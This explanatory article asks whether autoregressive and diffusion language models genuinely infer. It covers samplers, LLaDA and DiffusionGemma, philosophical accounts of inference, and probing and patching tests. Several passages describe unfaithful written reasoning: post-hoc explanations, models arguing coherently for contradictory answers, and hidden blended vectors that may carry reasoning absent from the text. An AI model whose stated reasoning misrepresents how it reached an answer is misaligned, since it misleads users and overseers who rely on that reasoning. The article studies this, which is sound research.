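# Do diffusion and autoregressive generative models perform genuine inference?

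## How do autoregressive and diffusion models arrive at an answer?

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images or video after training on many examples. The best-known kind, the large language model, now answers many questions by writing out a series of steps and then a conclusion, and the steps often read like a person's working notes. Researchers disagree about whether the network combines facts over several stages to reach a result or reproduces text that only looks like reasoning. They also disagree about whether the written steps contribute to the result, since a network could carry out real inference in its internal computation and still print an explanation that played no part in it.

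Autoregressive models generate text from left to right, one small piece at a time. Nearly all well-known chatbots are autoregressive. Diffusion models start from blanks or noise and refine the whole output over repeated passes. They became famous through image generators and have been usable for text since 2025. An autoregressive model produces words in the order they appear on the page, but a diffusion model may generate the conclusion at the bottom of the page before the argument above it.

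### Tokens, layers and probabilities

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, a text diffusion model with dimensions typical for its size. Its vocabulary has 126,464 tokens. The network turns each input token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, and sends the vectors through 32 layers. Like almost every current language model, LLaDA is a transformer, so each layer contains an operation called attention, which mixes information between positions in the text, followed by one that processes each position separately. The numbers that the layers produce are called activations. The model's internal computation happens in these activations, whether or not any of it appears in the output text.

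After the last layer, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. One run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass, and it produces no text. A separate and much simpler program, the sampler, then picks a token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities.

The two families can use similar networks. LLaDA, a diffusion model, has the same number of layers and the same vector length as LLaMA3 8B, an autoregressive model from Meta. The families differ in which positions attention can reach, what task the network is trained on, and how the sampler uses the probabilities.

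### One token after another

An autoregressive model assigns a probability to a text x of L tokens by multiplying one conditional probability per token:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The formula is exact for any text because it is the chain rule of probability. Generation works through the factors in order. The network takes the prompt as input and computes probabilities for the next token in one forward pass. The sampler then picks a token and appends it, and the longer text becomes the input to the next pass.

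The sampler only appends tokens, and no factor in the product conditions an early token on a later one. Attention in these models is also causal, so each position draws only on itself and the positions to its left. Activations at an early position therefore don't change when new tokens arrive, and software stores the relevant ones instead of recomputing them. If an early token is wrong, the model can write a correction later in the text, but it can't change the original token.

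In the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the DiffusionGemma team at Google DeepMind asked Gemma 4, Google's autoregressive model, for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning after it. Gemma 4 printed −1, worked through the arithmetic to −25, and then appended a correction, leaving the −1 at the top of the reply.

Chain-of-thought prompting is the usual way around this problem. The user tells the model to write intermediate steps before the final answer, so the steps are part of the input when the model generates the answer. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thinking Out of Order* that this only helps when the output format allows the reasoning to come first. If the format requires the conclusion first, an autoregressive model has to write it before any of the steps.

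Since 2024 developers have also trained models to write long reasoning without a special prompt. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview, released in September 2024, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek for R1, released in January 2025. In the simplest form of this training, the model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer can be checked. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the rewarded attempts more probable. Developers can also reward individual steps, but then a person or a program has to judge each one. When only the final answer is rewarded, training makes whatever text preceded a correct answer more probable, whether or not that text led to the answer.

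### Filling in a blank canvas

A masked diffusion language model practises a different task. To train LLaDA, Nie and colleagues took a text, drew a number t at random between 0 and 1, and replaced each token with a blank, called a mask, with probability t. At t = 0.1 most of the text is still there. At t = 0.95 almost nothing is. The network then had to predict the missing tokens in one forward pass, with attention running in both directions, so that words after a blank helped to fill it as much as words before it. The training loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

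loss = −(1/t) × Σ log p(original token | masked text)

with the sum running over the blanks and the whole expression averaged over many texts and many values of t. This loss is an upper limit on the negative log-probability of the original text, so a low loss guarantees that the model gives real text a reasonably high probability. It is also mathematically equivalent to training an autoregressive model on every possible order of the tokens at once. Left to right is then just one order among very many.

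To teach LLaDA to answer questions, the team repeated the procedure on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, masking only the responses. Generation runs the masking backwards:

1. The sampler places a canvas of blank positions after the prompt. The user sets its length L in advance.
2. One forward pass over the prompt and the canvas gives probabilities for every blank position at once. This is one denoising step.
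3. At each blank, the sampler takes the most probable token and records its probability as the model's confidence.
4. The sampler keeps the most confident tokens and turns all the others back into blanks, which researchers call remasking.
5. The next denoising step starts from the new canvas, and so on until no blanks remain.

With N denoising steps, the sampler keeps about L/N new tokens per step. LLaDA passes only the canvas from one step to the next. The network predicts a token for every blank, but the sampler discards the predictions it remasks, so the next forward pass predicts those tokens again with a few more tokens for context.

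With this sampler, LLaDA's predictions for blank positions can change at every step, but the sampler gives each token already placed a confidence of 1 and never revises it. The common description of diffusion models as revising their text is therefore only half true here. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) defines a token as committed from the first step after which it stays unmasked. A committed token is as final as one written by an autoregressive model, but LLaDA can commit tokens in different orders.

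Keeping the most confident tokens is a heuristic. In theory, the sampler should choose at random which predictions to remask. Nie and colleagues tested how much the choice matters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The base version of LLaDA, which had not yet been trained on responses, solved 52.3% of them with random remasking and 64.7% with confidence-based remasking. The instruction-following version fell from 72.0% with random remasking to 12.9% with confidence-based remasking. The team had padded short training responses with end-of-text tokens, so the network predicts these tokens with high confidence, and the sampler fills the output with them before it has produced much of an answer.

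Block-by-block decoding fixes this. The sampler divides the canvas into blocks and completes them from left to right, but can fill the positions within each block in any order. With blocks of 32 positions, the instruction-following version solved 73.8%. For their main GSM8K result, Nie and colleagues used blocks of only eight positions and as many denoising steps as tokens. This is close to left-to-right generation, so a LLaDA score may not be due to diffusion alone.

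When a diffusion language model fills several positions in one step, it predicts each token from the sequence as it stood at the start of the step, without accounting for the other tokens it is choosing. Two tokens can therefore each be plausible but incompatible with each other. Using more steps reduces this risk but takes longer. Nie and colleagues found that LLaDA's accuracy rose as the number of steps approached the number of tokens.

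### Three boxes of apples

Suppose a model is asked how many apples are left if there are 3 boxes of 4 apples and someone eats 2. It replies "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10." If every number and symbol is one token, the reply has twelve tokens. The runs shown here are invented, but the procedures are real.

An autoregressive model needs twelve forward passes:

| Forward pass | Token or tokens added | Fixed text afterwards |
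|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 3, ×, 4, = | 3 × 4 = |
| 5 | 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| 6 to 10 | comma, 12, −, 2, = | 3 × 4 = 12 , 12 − 2 = |
| 11 | 10 | 3 × 4 = 12 , 12 − 2 = 10 |
| 12 | full stop | 3 × 4 = 12 , 12 − 2 = 10 . |

By pass 11 the input contains "12 − 2 =", so a single subtraction produces 10. If pass 5 had added 3 and 4 instead of multiplying them, the resulting 7 would have been part of the input to every later pass.

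A masked diffusion model with a canvas of twelve positions and four denoising steps commits three tokens per step. One possible run looks like this:

| Denoising step | Canvas afterwards | Newly committed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ | nothing |
| 1 | □ □ □ = □ □ □ □ □ = □ . | both equals signs, full stop |
| 2 | 3 × 4 = □ □ □ □ □ = □ . | 3, ×, 4 |
| 3 | 3 × 4 = 12 □ □ − 2 = □ . | first 12, −, 2 |
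| 4 | 3 × 4 = 12 , 12 − 2 = 10 . | comma, second 12, 10 |

The answer belongs in position 11, and the network predicts a token for that position in every step. Perhaps 12 is the leading candidate in step 1, with a probability of 0.3, and the sampler discards it. Perhaps 10 takes the lead in step 3, but the sampler doesn't commit it yet because three other tokens have higher confidence. The prediction has then stabilised, meaning that the leading candidate no longer changes, one step before the sampler commits it. In step 4 the sampler commits the second 12 and the 10 together. Neither depends on the other, although both can depend on the first 12, which was already on the canvas.

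Now suppose that 10 had been among the three most confident tokens in step 2. The sampler would have made it permanent while the position for "12" was still blank, then filled in the multiplication around the finished answer. The printed reply could be identical, so we would need a log of the denoising steps to distinguish the two runs. Blocks of six positions would prevent this order, because the sampler would have to complete "3 × 4 = 12 ," before it could commit anything in the second half.

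Neither table shows what happens inside the forward passes. An autoregressive network might already have 10 in its activations when it writes the first "3", and a diffusion network might compute the answer long before the sampler accepts it. Yeom and colleagues give the same caution about their own logs, which record a visible order, not the order of computation in the network. How much a single pass could compute in principle depends on the architecture.

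### LLaDA, Dream and DiffusionGemma

Most experiments on reasoning in text diffusion use one of three models. LLaDA, from Renmin University of China and the technology company Ant Group, has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. It was never trained to generate text left to right, so it is the purest example of a diffusion model among the three.

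In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) at the University of Hong Kong and Huawei built Dream by starting from the trained weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model, and continuing training with masks on 580 billion tokens. An autoregressive network uses the activations at one position to predict the token at the next, and Dream keeps this one-position shift when it fills in masked tokens. Starting from Qwen2.5 helped Dream solve 77.2% of GSM8K problems, against 70.9% for LLaDA, with about a quarter of LLaDA's training data. It also makes comparisons harder to interpret, because an ability or weakness of Dream may come from Qwen2.5 rather than from diffusion.

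DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, departs further from the recipe. It too began as an autoregressive model, the version of Gemma 4 with about 25 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. It uses no masks. Its canvas starts with random tokens from the vocabulary in all 256 positions, so the answer to the apple problem would begin as gibberish.

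At each step, DiffusionGemma's sampler draws a candidate token for every position in the canvas, the block of text being generated. It ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over different tokens. It accepts candidates from the lowest entropy upwards until a small budget runs out, and puts fresh random tokens everywhere else. According to the technical report, later steps can still overwrite an accepted token while its canvas is open, so the description of the model as "locking in correct tokens" in the launch post, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), is less exact. The sampler stops when average entropy is very low and the leading candidates have stayed the same for two steps in a row, or after 48 steps. It takes about 12 steps on average. The canvas then freezes, and a new one opens after it.

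DiffusionGemma also passes a blend of token vectors from each step to the next, along with the tokens themselves. For each position, the sampler multiplies the vector for every token in the vocabulary by that token's current probability and adds up the results. If position 11 has a 60% probability of being "12" and a 40% probability of being "10", the next forward pass receives a blend of those two vectors along with whatever token is on the canvas. LLaDA would discard this information. People cannot read the blend directly, and Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examine whether it can carry reasoning that never appears in the text in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*

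DiffusionGemma is a hybrid when it writes long replies. Text within a canvas can form in any order, but the model generates the canvases autoregressively, one after another. In its thinking mode, where it writes out reasoning before it responds, it averaged about 4,000 tokens per problem across seven benchmarks, or roughly sixteen canvases. On such problems, the early reasoning is fixed well before the model starts the canvas with the final answer. Shorter GSM8K problems averaged 883 tokens and only 43 forward passes, whereas a plain autoregressive model would need one pass per token.

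### Where diffusion language models stand

Speed is the main reason to build diffusion language models. A chip that serves a single user spends most of its time moving the network's weights out of memory, so processing 256 positions doesn't take much longer than processing one. A DiffusionGemma step takes 3.2 times as long as a Gemma 4 step but yields about 20 tokens.

This comes with some loss of quality, which the DiffusionGemma team measured in August 2026. The table gives percentage scores on four benchmarks, all with written reasoning switched on. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, GPQA Diamond consists of expert-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Mercury 2 is a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs.

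| | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| AIME 2026 | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 |

The models now score about the same on grade-school problems. On the harder tests, DiffusionGemma trails Gemma 4, the model it came from, and O'Donoghue and Flennerhag recommend Gemma 4 wherever quality matters most. The second column shows DiffusionGemma's weights run with an ordinary left-to-right sampler, a change that alone adds 15 points on AIME. The left-to-right replies were also longer, and the team had trained the diffusion mode to finish in few steps, so the gain doesn't establish that left-to-right writing is better for mathematics. Mercury 2, a diffusion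 model, beats Gemma 4 on both AIME and LiveCodeBench, so diffusion does not seem to rule out strong results. Inception Labs has kept Mercury 2's weights closed, however, so outsiders cannot inspect its activations.

*LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports scaling diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters. It also notes that those trained from scratch, rather than adapted from autoregressive models, still lag behind the best autoregressive models and have mostly stayed at 8 billion parameters or fewer. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) have since trained an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, and it gained 14.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. Engels and colleagues noted in June 2026 that most of the leading systems remain autoregressive.

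### Images and video

Diffusion was first used for images, which have no tokens to commit. An image or video model works on continuous values, such as the brightness of each pixel. It starts from random values, which look like static, and each denoising step shifts all of them a little towards a clean picture. A step can make a pixel slightly darker, but it can't change a token such as "10" slightly. The first researchers to apply diffusion to text let the token vectors change continuously and rounded them to the nearest token at the end. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the vectors often ended up in regions that correspond to no word, and rounding them produced incoherent text.

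## What would count as genuine inference, and how can it be tested?

People who work on AI use the word "inference" in three ways. The dispute is about the oldest, which is drawing a conclusion from premises. The other two would settle the question too easily. Engineers mean running a trained model, as opposed to training it, and any generative model can be run, even if its output is gibberish. Statisticians mean estimating something unknown from data, such as a country's average income from a survey, and a language model arguably does this whenever it computes probabilities for the next token. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that what people call reasoning in language models is not meaningfully separate from inference under uncertainty. That may be a fair description, but it doesn't distinguish a network that solves the apple problem by multiplying and subtracting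 from one that recognises a familiar question and recalls "10", because both end up assigning a high probability to the same token.

### What philosophers require

The philosopher Paul Boghossian gives one of the most demanding accounts of inference in this older sense. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. The step is quick and takes little effort, but the person still does it consciously. Boghossian's "taking condition" requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of this. Smithies quotes this condition in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* in order to reject it.

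*Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) defends the condition against the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who sets a weaker requirement. Kornblith's example is the piping plover, a bird that fakes a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. Once a plover has learned that a particular animal is harmless, it stops faking the injury around that animal. Kornblith calls this reasoning because new and stored information interact on the basis of their content. Boghossian replies with the example of a gloomy Woody Allen character who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but he hasn't inferred it, because having fun is not his reason for believing that there is suffering.

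The taking condition faces a regress that Lewis Carroll described in an 1895 dialogue. A tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but asks Achilles why it should also accept the conclusion Z. Achilles answers that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise agrees, has him write this down as premise C, and asks why it should accept Z given A, B and C. Achilles now needs a premise D, and so on without end.

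Boghossian finds two such regresses in his own account. If a thinker needs an inference to see that the premises support the conclusion, that inference needs an earlier act of taking, which needs another inference. And if the thinker grasps a general rule, applying it to a particular case looks like a further inference. He answers that people grasp the most basic rules by intuition, and that a general state of mind can guide action directly. For example, a tennis player who intends to return balls on the left with a backhand does so without deducing each shot from that intention. Crispin Wright (2012) and Smithies would rather drop the taking condition. Smithies argues that it can't explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

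The tennis player example is a useful concession. At some point a thinker has to move from premises to conclusion by a rule that is built into how the thinker works, not by another premise. Functional accounts start from this point and hold that a thinker infers when the contents of the premises produce the conclusion through such a rule, whether or not the thinker is aware of it. This still excludes the gloomy man, because his habit links one pair of thoughts and wouldn't link another pair of the same logical form.

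Boghossian excludes machines from the kind of inference that interests him because it requires thinkers to be responsible for reasoning well or badly. People don't hold a machine responsible, but at most its designers, builders or users. This reason has little to do with how machines compute, and he allows that content-sensitive transitions with a specified functional role may well account for what people call inference in machines. Anyone who adopts his definition can therefore answer "no" for every model without running an experiment, but will still not know whether a model calculated a product or recalled it.

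### The argument over parrots

The sceptics' best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. In her slides, Bender defines it as a language model that is "haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to what they mean.

This definition contains two charges, which need different answers. One is that a language model has no access to what its words are about. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) points out that this can't settle whether models reason, because logical validity doesn't depend on content. Q follows from "if P then Q" and "P" whatever P and Q are. The paper is still cautious about saying that models reason, because it holds that a model that appears to reason correctly does so by mimicking well-formed arguments from its training text or prompt.

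The other charge concerns the process. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post that sorts the versions of the argument, argues that "stitching together" fits a table of how often one token follows another better than it fits a transformer. It considers another version harder to dismiss, that models lack the internal operations that make up reasoning even if their output is indistinguishable from it. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) takes roughly this view. It argues that a model often prints "fire" after "smoke" because the two words frequently occur together in its training data as cause and effect, and that the result only resembles an inference to the best explanation. This explanation could hold for smoke and fire but not for arithmetic, so researchers have to check the mechanism case by case.

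Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, directs his objection at the written reasoning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper whose subtitle begins "Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens", accept that models do better when they produce tokens before the answer. They doubt that those tokens lead to the answer in any logical way that a reader could follow. They suggest, as a speculation, that the tokens work as an addition to the prompt. For a task T there may be some extra text A such that

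P(model solves T | T and A) > P(model solves T | T alone)

and training may teach the model to generate such text for itself. Nothing in the inequality requires A to be true, relevant or even readable. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares the process to mumbling words to jog one's memory. He thinks that models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

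DeepSeek's R1 sometimes writes "aha" in the middle of its reasoning, which DeepSeek presented as one of the model's most impressive behaviours. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that R1 has no internal state that could suddenly change, because the next forward pass differs from the previous one only by a single token of input. That small difference in input doesn't rule out a sudden internal change, because each pass also computes activations that depend on all the text so far, and these could reflect a mistake before R1 writes anything about it. The architecture is compatible with "aha" being a symptom of that or just decoration.

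Others accept a functional or purely behavioural standard. *Language and Thought* (2025) counts a system as a general reasoner if it regularly makes reasonably good inferences across many of the subjects that people can reason about, and says that this isn't a high bar. It adds that even a model that only repeated old text would face a hard inference problem in choosing which text to repeat. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, go further. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, which they say can be purely behavioural. On this view, a model that successfully imitates thinking out loud is reasoning, although they concede that it is brittle and lacks common sense. They would drop the parrot metaphor because models, unlike parrots, gain information from their own utterances.

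Neither side disputes the results. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than to qualify their abilities by how they work. That is sensible for a proof, because other people can check it. It is less helpful when nobody can check the answer, and it doesn't distinguish a system that calculates its answers from one that looks up correct answers.

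### A working standard

A standard that experiments can apply has to look at what happens between the question and the answer, and has to leave aside consciousness and responsibility, which experiments on networks can't measure. On this standard, a model performs multi-step inference on a type of problem if:

1. it computes intermediate results, either in its activations or in the text it writes;
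2. those results cause the answer, so that changing one of them changes the answer to match;
3. the same procedure works on new cases that the model can't have memorised.

A lookup table is the clearest example of a system that gives correct answers without inference. A table with a million entries could store the answer to every apple problem with three numbers from 0 to 99 and never make a mistake. For 3 × 4 − 2, it would return 10 without computing 12. If someone added the working to each entry, the table would print "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10", but the 12 would still have no effect on the answer. Changing it to 13 would leave the stored 10 unchanged.

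The table also fails on any sum it doesn't contain. To cover every sum of ten such numbers, it would need 100¹⁰ entries, or 100 billion billion, while LLaDA has 8 billion parameters. A model that gets sums of that length right across the whole range can't be looking each one up. It could still be combining smaller memorised facts, as people do with multiplication tables, but that would count as inference here.

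A pocket calculator passes this test. It holds the 12 in memory and subtracts 2 from it, so it would display 11 if a fault turned the 12 into 13, and it handles any numbers that fit on the display. Boghossian would say it infers nothing, and many readers will agree with him. Those readers can take "inference" here to mean "the multi-step computation that inference would need". A language model that passes has also worked out from a sentence about boxes that it should multiply, which the calculator can't do.

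A model can partly pass a test for inference, for instance if its procedure works on larger numbers but not on longer problems. It can also pass a test of its activations but fail a test of its written reasoning. In that case the model infers, but the reasoning it writes is not the inference that produced the answer.

### Altering the problem

The simplest test doesn't require looking inside the network. Researchers take a problem that a model solves and change something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the names, or something that should, such as the numbers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses planning tasks to explain that changing the names shouldn't affect a true reasoning system, because the underlying logic stays the same. If a model can count apples but fails when they are renamed "glorps", it was relying on the wording to some extent.

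The main difficulty is that altering a problem rarely changes only one thing. An invented word may take up several tokens, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, and an extra sentence gives the model more to misread. Any of these could cause a model to fail even if its procedure is sound. Success is also ambiguous, because the training data may have contained problems very similar to a supposedly new one. The test is best at measuring whether a system applies an algorithm reliably, which is what Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine he wants from AI, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning.

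Altering a question can also expose written reasoning that played no part in the answer. Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. One such pair could be a mistake, but when a model does this systematically, a bias towards "yes" explains its answers better than the facts in its arguments do.

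### Timing the answer

A researcher can cut off a model's written reasoning at any point and make it answer immediately, to see what answer it has reached. With a diffusion model, the log of denoising steps gives similar information without interrupting the model, since it records when the answer stabilises and when the sampler commits it. If the model had already settled on 10 before it wrote "3 × 4 = 12", that line is post-hoc reasoning and didn't produce the 10.

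The model may still have inferred the answer, because a network could multiply in some layers and subtract in later ones within a single forward pass, before the first word of the explanation. A pupil who does the sum in her head and then writes out the steps also knows the answer early. Recalling the answer from memory would give the same timing, so timing alone can't distinguish recall from fast calculation. To tell them apart, researchers need problems that the model can't have memorised, or evidence of the 12 inside the network.

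An early answer may also be a guess that happens to match. If half the correct answers in a test are "yes", a model that leans towards "yes" will seem to have settled half of its correct answers from the start. Researchers therefore have to compare the score of the early answers with that of a default guess.

A late answer is hard to interpret because each additional token requires another forward pass, and the model might benefit from that extra computation even if the words themselves contribute nothing. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Extra denoising steps could help a diffusion model in the same way.

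### Editing the written reasoning

If a model's written steps produce its answer, changing the steps should change the answer. For example, a researcher can replace the 12 in "3 × 4 = 12" with 13 and let the model continue. If the model's new answer follows from 13, it used the altered line. If the new answer is wrong in some unrelated way, the edit may only have confused the model, so the specific wrong answer is more informative than the drop in accuracy. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models with five kinds of change: arithmetic errors, faulty unit conversions, sycophancy (undue agreement with someone else's view), skipped steps and superfluous steps.

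If the model still writes 10, the result is ambiguous. It may have ignored the line, or it may have processed the line closely enough to detect and correct the mistake. These explanations imply nearly opposite roles for the text but produce the same score. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that larger models withstood arithmetic errors better, which fits either explanation. A skipped step is ambiguous too, because the model may supply the missing result in its activations.

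Kambhampati's group instead changed the text during training. They trained transformers to find paths through mazes, pairing each maze with the record of a search algorithm working on a different maze, and accuracy held up. So a model can learn to solve such problems without meaningful intermediate text. This experiment can't show whether a model trained on meaningful text uses it.

### Reading activations with probes

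The remaining tests need access to the network's activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one piece of information from them. To look for the product in the apple problem, a researcher would run the model on thousands of versions with different numbers and save the activation vector h at a chosen layer and position each time. The researcher labels each vector with the correct product and trains the probe to predict the label. The usual probe is linear and gives each possible product k a score:

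score(k) = w_k · h + b_k

Here w_k is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h, and b_k is a learned constant. The probe predicts the k with the highest score. The researcher then tests the probe on problems it was not trained on.

If the probe finds the 12 far more often than chance, the activations contain information about the 12, but the network may not use it. A model that recalls the 10 from memory might also have a trace of the 12 in its activations, because "3 × 4" and "12" often appear together in training text.

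A probe can also compute the answer itself. If h contains the 3 and the 4, a flexible enough classifier can learn to multiply them, and the researcher will then find a product that the network never computed. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and it helps to test them on pairs of numbers that were missing from the probe's training data. A probe that finds nothing is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be at another position or in a form that a linear formula can't extract.

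### Steering and activation patching

To find out whether the network uses a piece of information, researchers change it and watch the output. In steering, they add a chosen direction v to the activations, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

One common way to get v is to subtract the average activations on one set of problems from the average on another, say those with a product of 12 from those with a product of 13. If adding v moves the answer from 10 to 11, the direction affects the output, but it might only make the token "11" more probable without changing any calculation. Adding v on a problem where someone eats 5 apples helps rule this out, because the answer should move from 7 to 8 if v changes the product. A large α can also produce activations that the network never reaches by itself, where strange output means very little.

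Activation patching replaces activations with real ones from another run. Suppose the original problem has 3 boxes of 4 apples and someone eats 2, and the second problem has 5 boxes of 6 apples and someone eats 3. The correct answers are 10 and 27. A researcher runs the model on both, copies the activations at one layer and position from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. The new answer indicates what the copied activations carried:

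| What the copied activations carry | Answer after patching |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 3 × 4 − 2 = 10 |
| The number of boxes, 5 | 5 × 4 − 2 = 18 |
| The number of apples per box, 6 | 3 × 6 − 2 = 16 |
| The number eaten, 3 | 3 × 4 − 3 = 9 |
| The product, 30 | 30 − 2 = 28 |
| The final answer, 27 | 27 |

An answer of 28 is strong evidence that the model computed an intermediate result. Neither problem has 28 as its answer, so the model can't have recalled it as the answer to one of them. The evidence isn't quite conclusive, because the patch would also produce 28 if the activations carried the 5 and the 6 as separate numbers, not yet multiplied. The researcher therefore has to repeat the patch at different layers or combine it with a probe.

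An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the network may hold copies of the 12 at several positions. Overwriting one copy would then leave the answer unchanged even though it depends on the 12. Mixing two runs can also create a combination of activations that neither run would have produced, as strong steering does.

Patching works differently in the two families of models. An autoregressive model reuses its stored activations, so a single patch can affect the rest of the reply. LLaDA carries only the canvas from one denoising step to the next, so a patch can affect later steps only by changing which tokens the sampler commits. Researchers therefore have to measure the patch's effect within the same step or reapply it at every later step.

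## How much step-by-step computation does each architecture allow?

In the apple problem, the subtraction can't start until the multiplication has finished. A transformer handles such a dependency in successive layers, because each layer can only use results from earlier ones. LLaDA has 32 layers, so the chain of consecutive operations in one forward pass has a fixed maximum length. A longer prompt gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't raise that maximum.

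This becomes a problem when the chain of steps grows with the input. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the model has to give their final order after a series of shuffles listed in the prompt. The obvious method applies one shuffle after another, so a thousand shuffles take a thousand consecutive steps. Checking whether the cups end up in a particular order means recognising a regular language, which is a set of inputs that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can identify by reading once from left to right. Here the machine needs 120 states, one for each possible order of the cups.

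### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared transformers that answer immediately with transformers that first write intermediate tokens. Earlier proofs, several of them their own, had shown that the first kind can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve if they may become wider as the input grows, but not deeper. The circuits use simple logic gates and gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, TC⁰ does not include the cup problem or the problem of finding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

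An autoregressive model can get round this limit by writing down the order of the cups after each shuffle. That order is then part of the input to the next forward pass, which only has to apply one more shuffle. Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps on an input of n tokens:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
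| About log n | Slightly more at best, and still not the one-way streets |
| In proportion to n | Every regular language, including the cups |
| In proportion to n² | The one-way streets as well |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

They proved what written steps make possible by constructing a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at one machine step per token. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a small change to how layers normalise their inputs, but the limits in the table hold without these changes. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that written steps let a transformer with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

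These results concern inputs of unlimited length. A given network that can't write down intermediate steps must fail on a long enough list of shuffles, but the theorem doesn't specify how long, and that length could be very large. Two neighbouring shuffles are equivalent to one combined shuffle, so a network can merge them in pairs and halve the list each time. If each round of merging took two layers, 32 layers would be enough for 16 rounds, or 65,536 shuffles. So a model that handles twenty shuffles without written steps doesn't contradict the theorem.

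### Many intermediate results at once

A denoising step is also a forward pass of fixed depth, so a diffusion model needs several steps for a long chain. But it can write down many intermediate results in each step. With eight shuffles, it could write down four merged pairs in the first step, two merged groups of four in the second and the final result in the third. For 1,024 shuffles, this takes ten denoising steps and 1,023 positions on the canvas. An autoregressive model that writes the order after every shuffle produces about as much text but needs about a thousand forward passes.

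Svete and Sabharwal (2025) made this advantage precise in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* by proving that masked diffusion models can solve the same problems as padded looped transformers. A looped transformer runs its input through the same block of layers repeatedly, and padding adds blank positions as working space. Each loop corresponds to a denoising step, and each blank to a position on the canvas. The diffusion model needs a somewhat larger canvas because it passes only tokens from one step to the next, while a looped transformer passes whole activation vectors. Passing only tokens also limits the diffusion model's opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of computation without a state that people can read.

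Several results follow from this equivalence and from a direct comparison with written reasoning:

- With a fixed number of denoising steps, regardless of input length, a masked diffusion model is no more powerful than a single forward pass.
- With about log N steps for an input of N tokens, it can recognise every regular language, on a canvas that grows only in proportion to the input. A chain-of-thought transformer with about log N written tokens can't do this, assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up.
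- It can solve anything that a chain-of-thought transformer can solve, in the same number of steps. The canvas may have to grow with the square of the length, because attention that runs in both directions has to imitate attention that runs only backwards.
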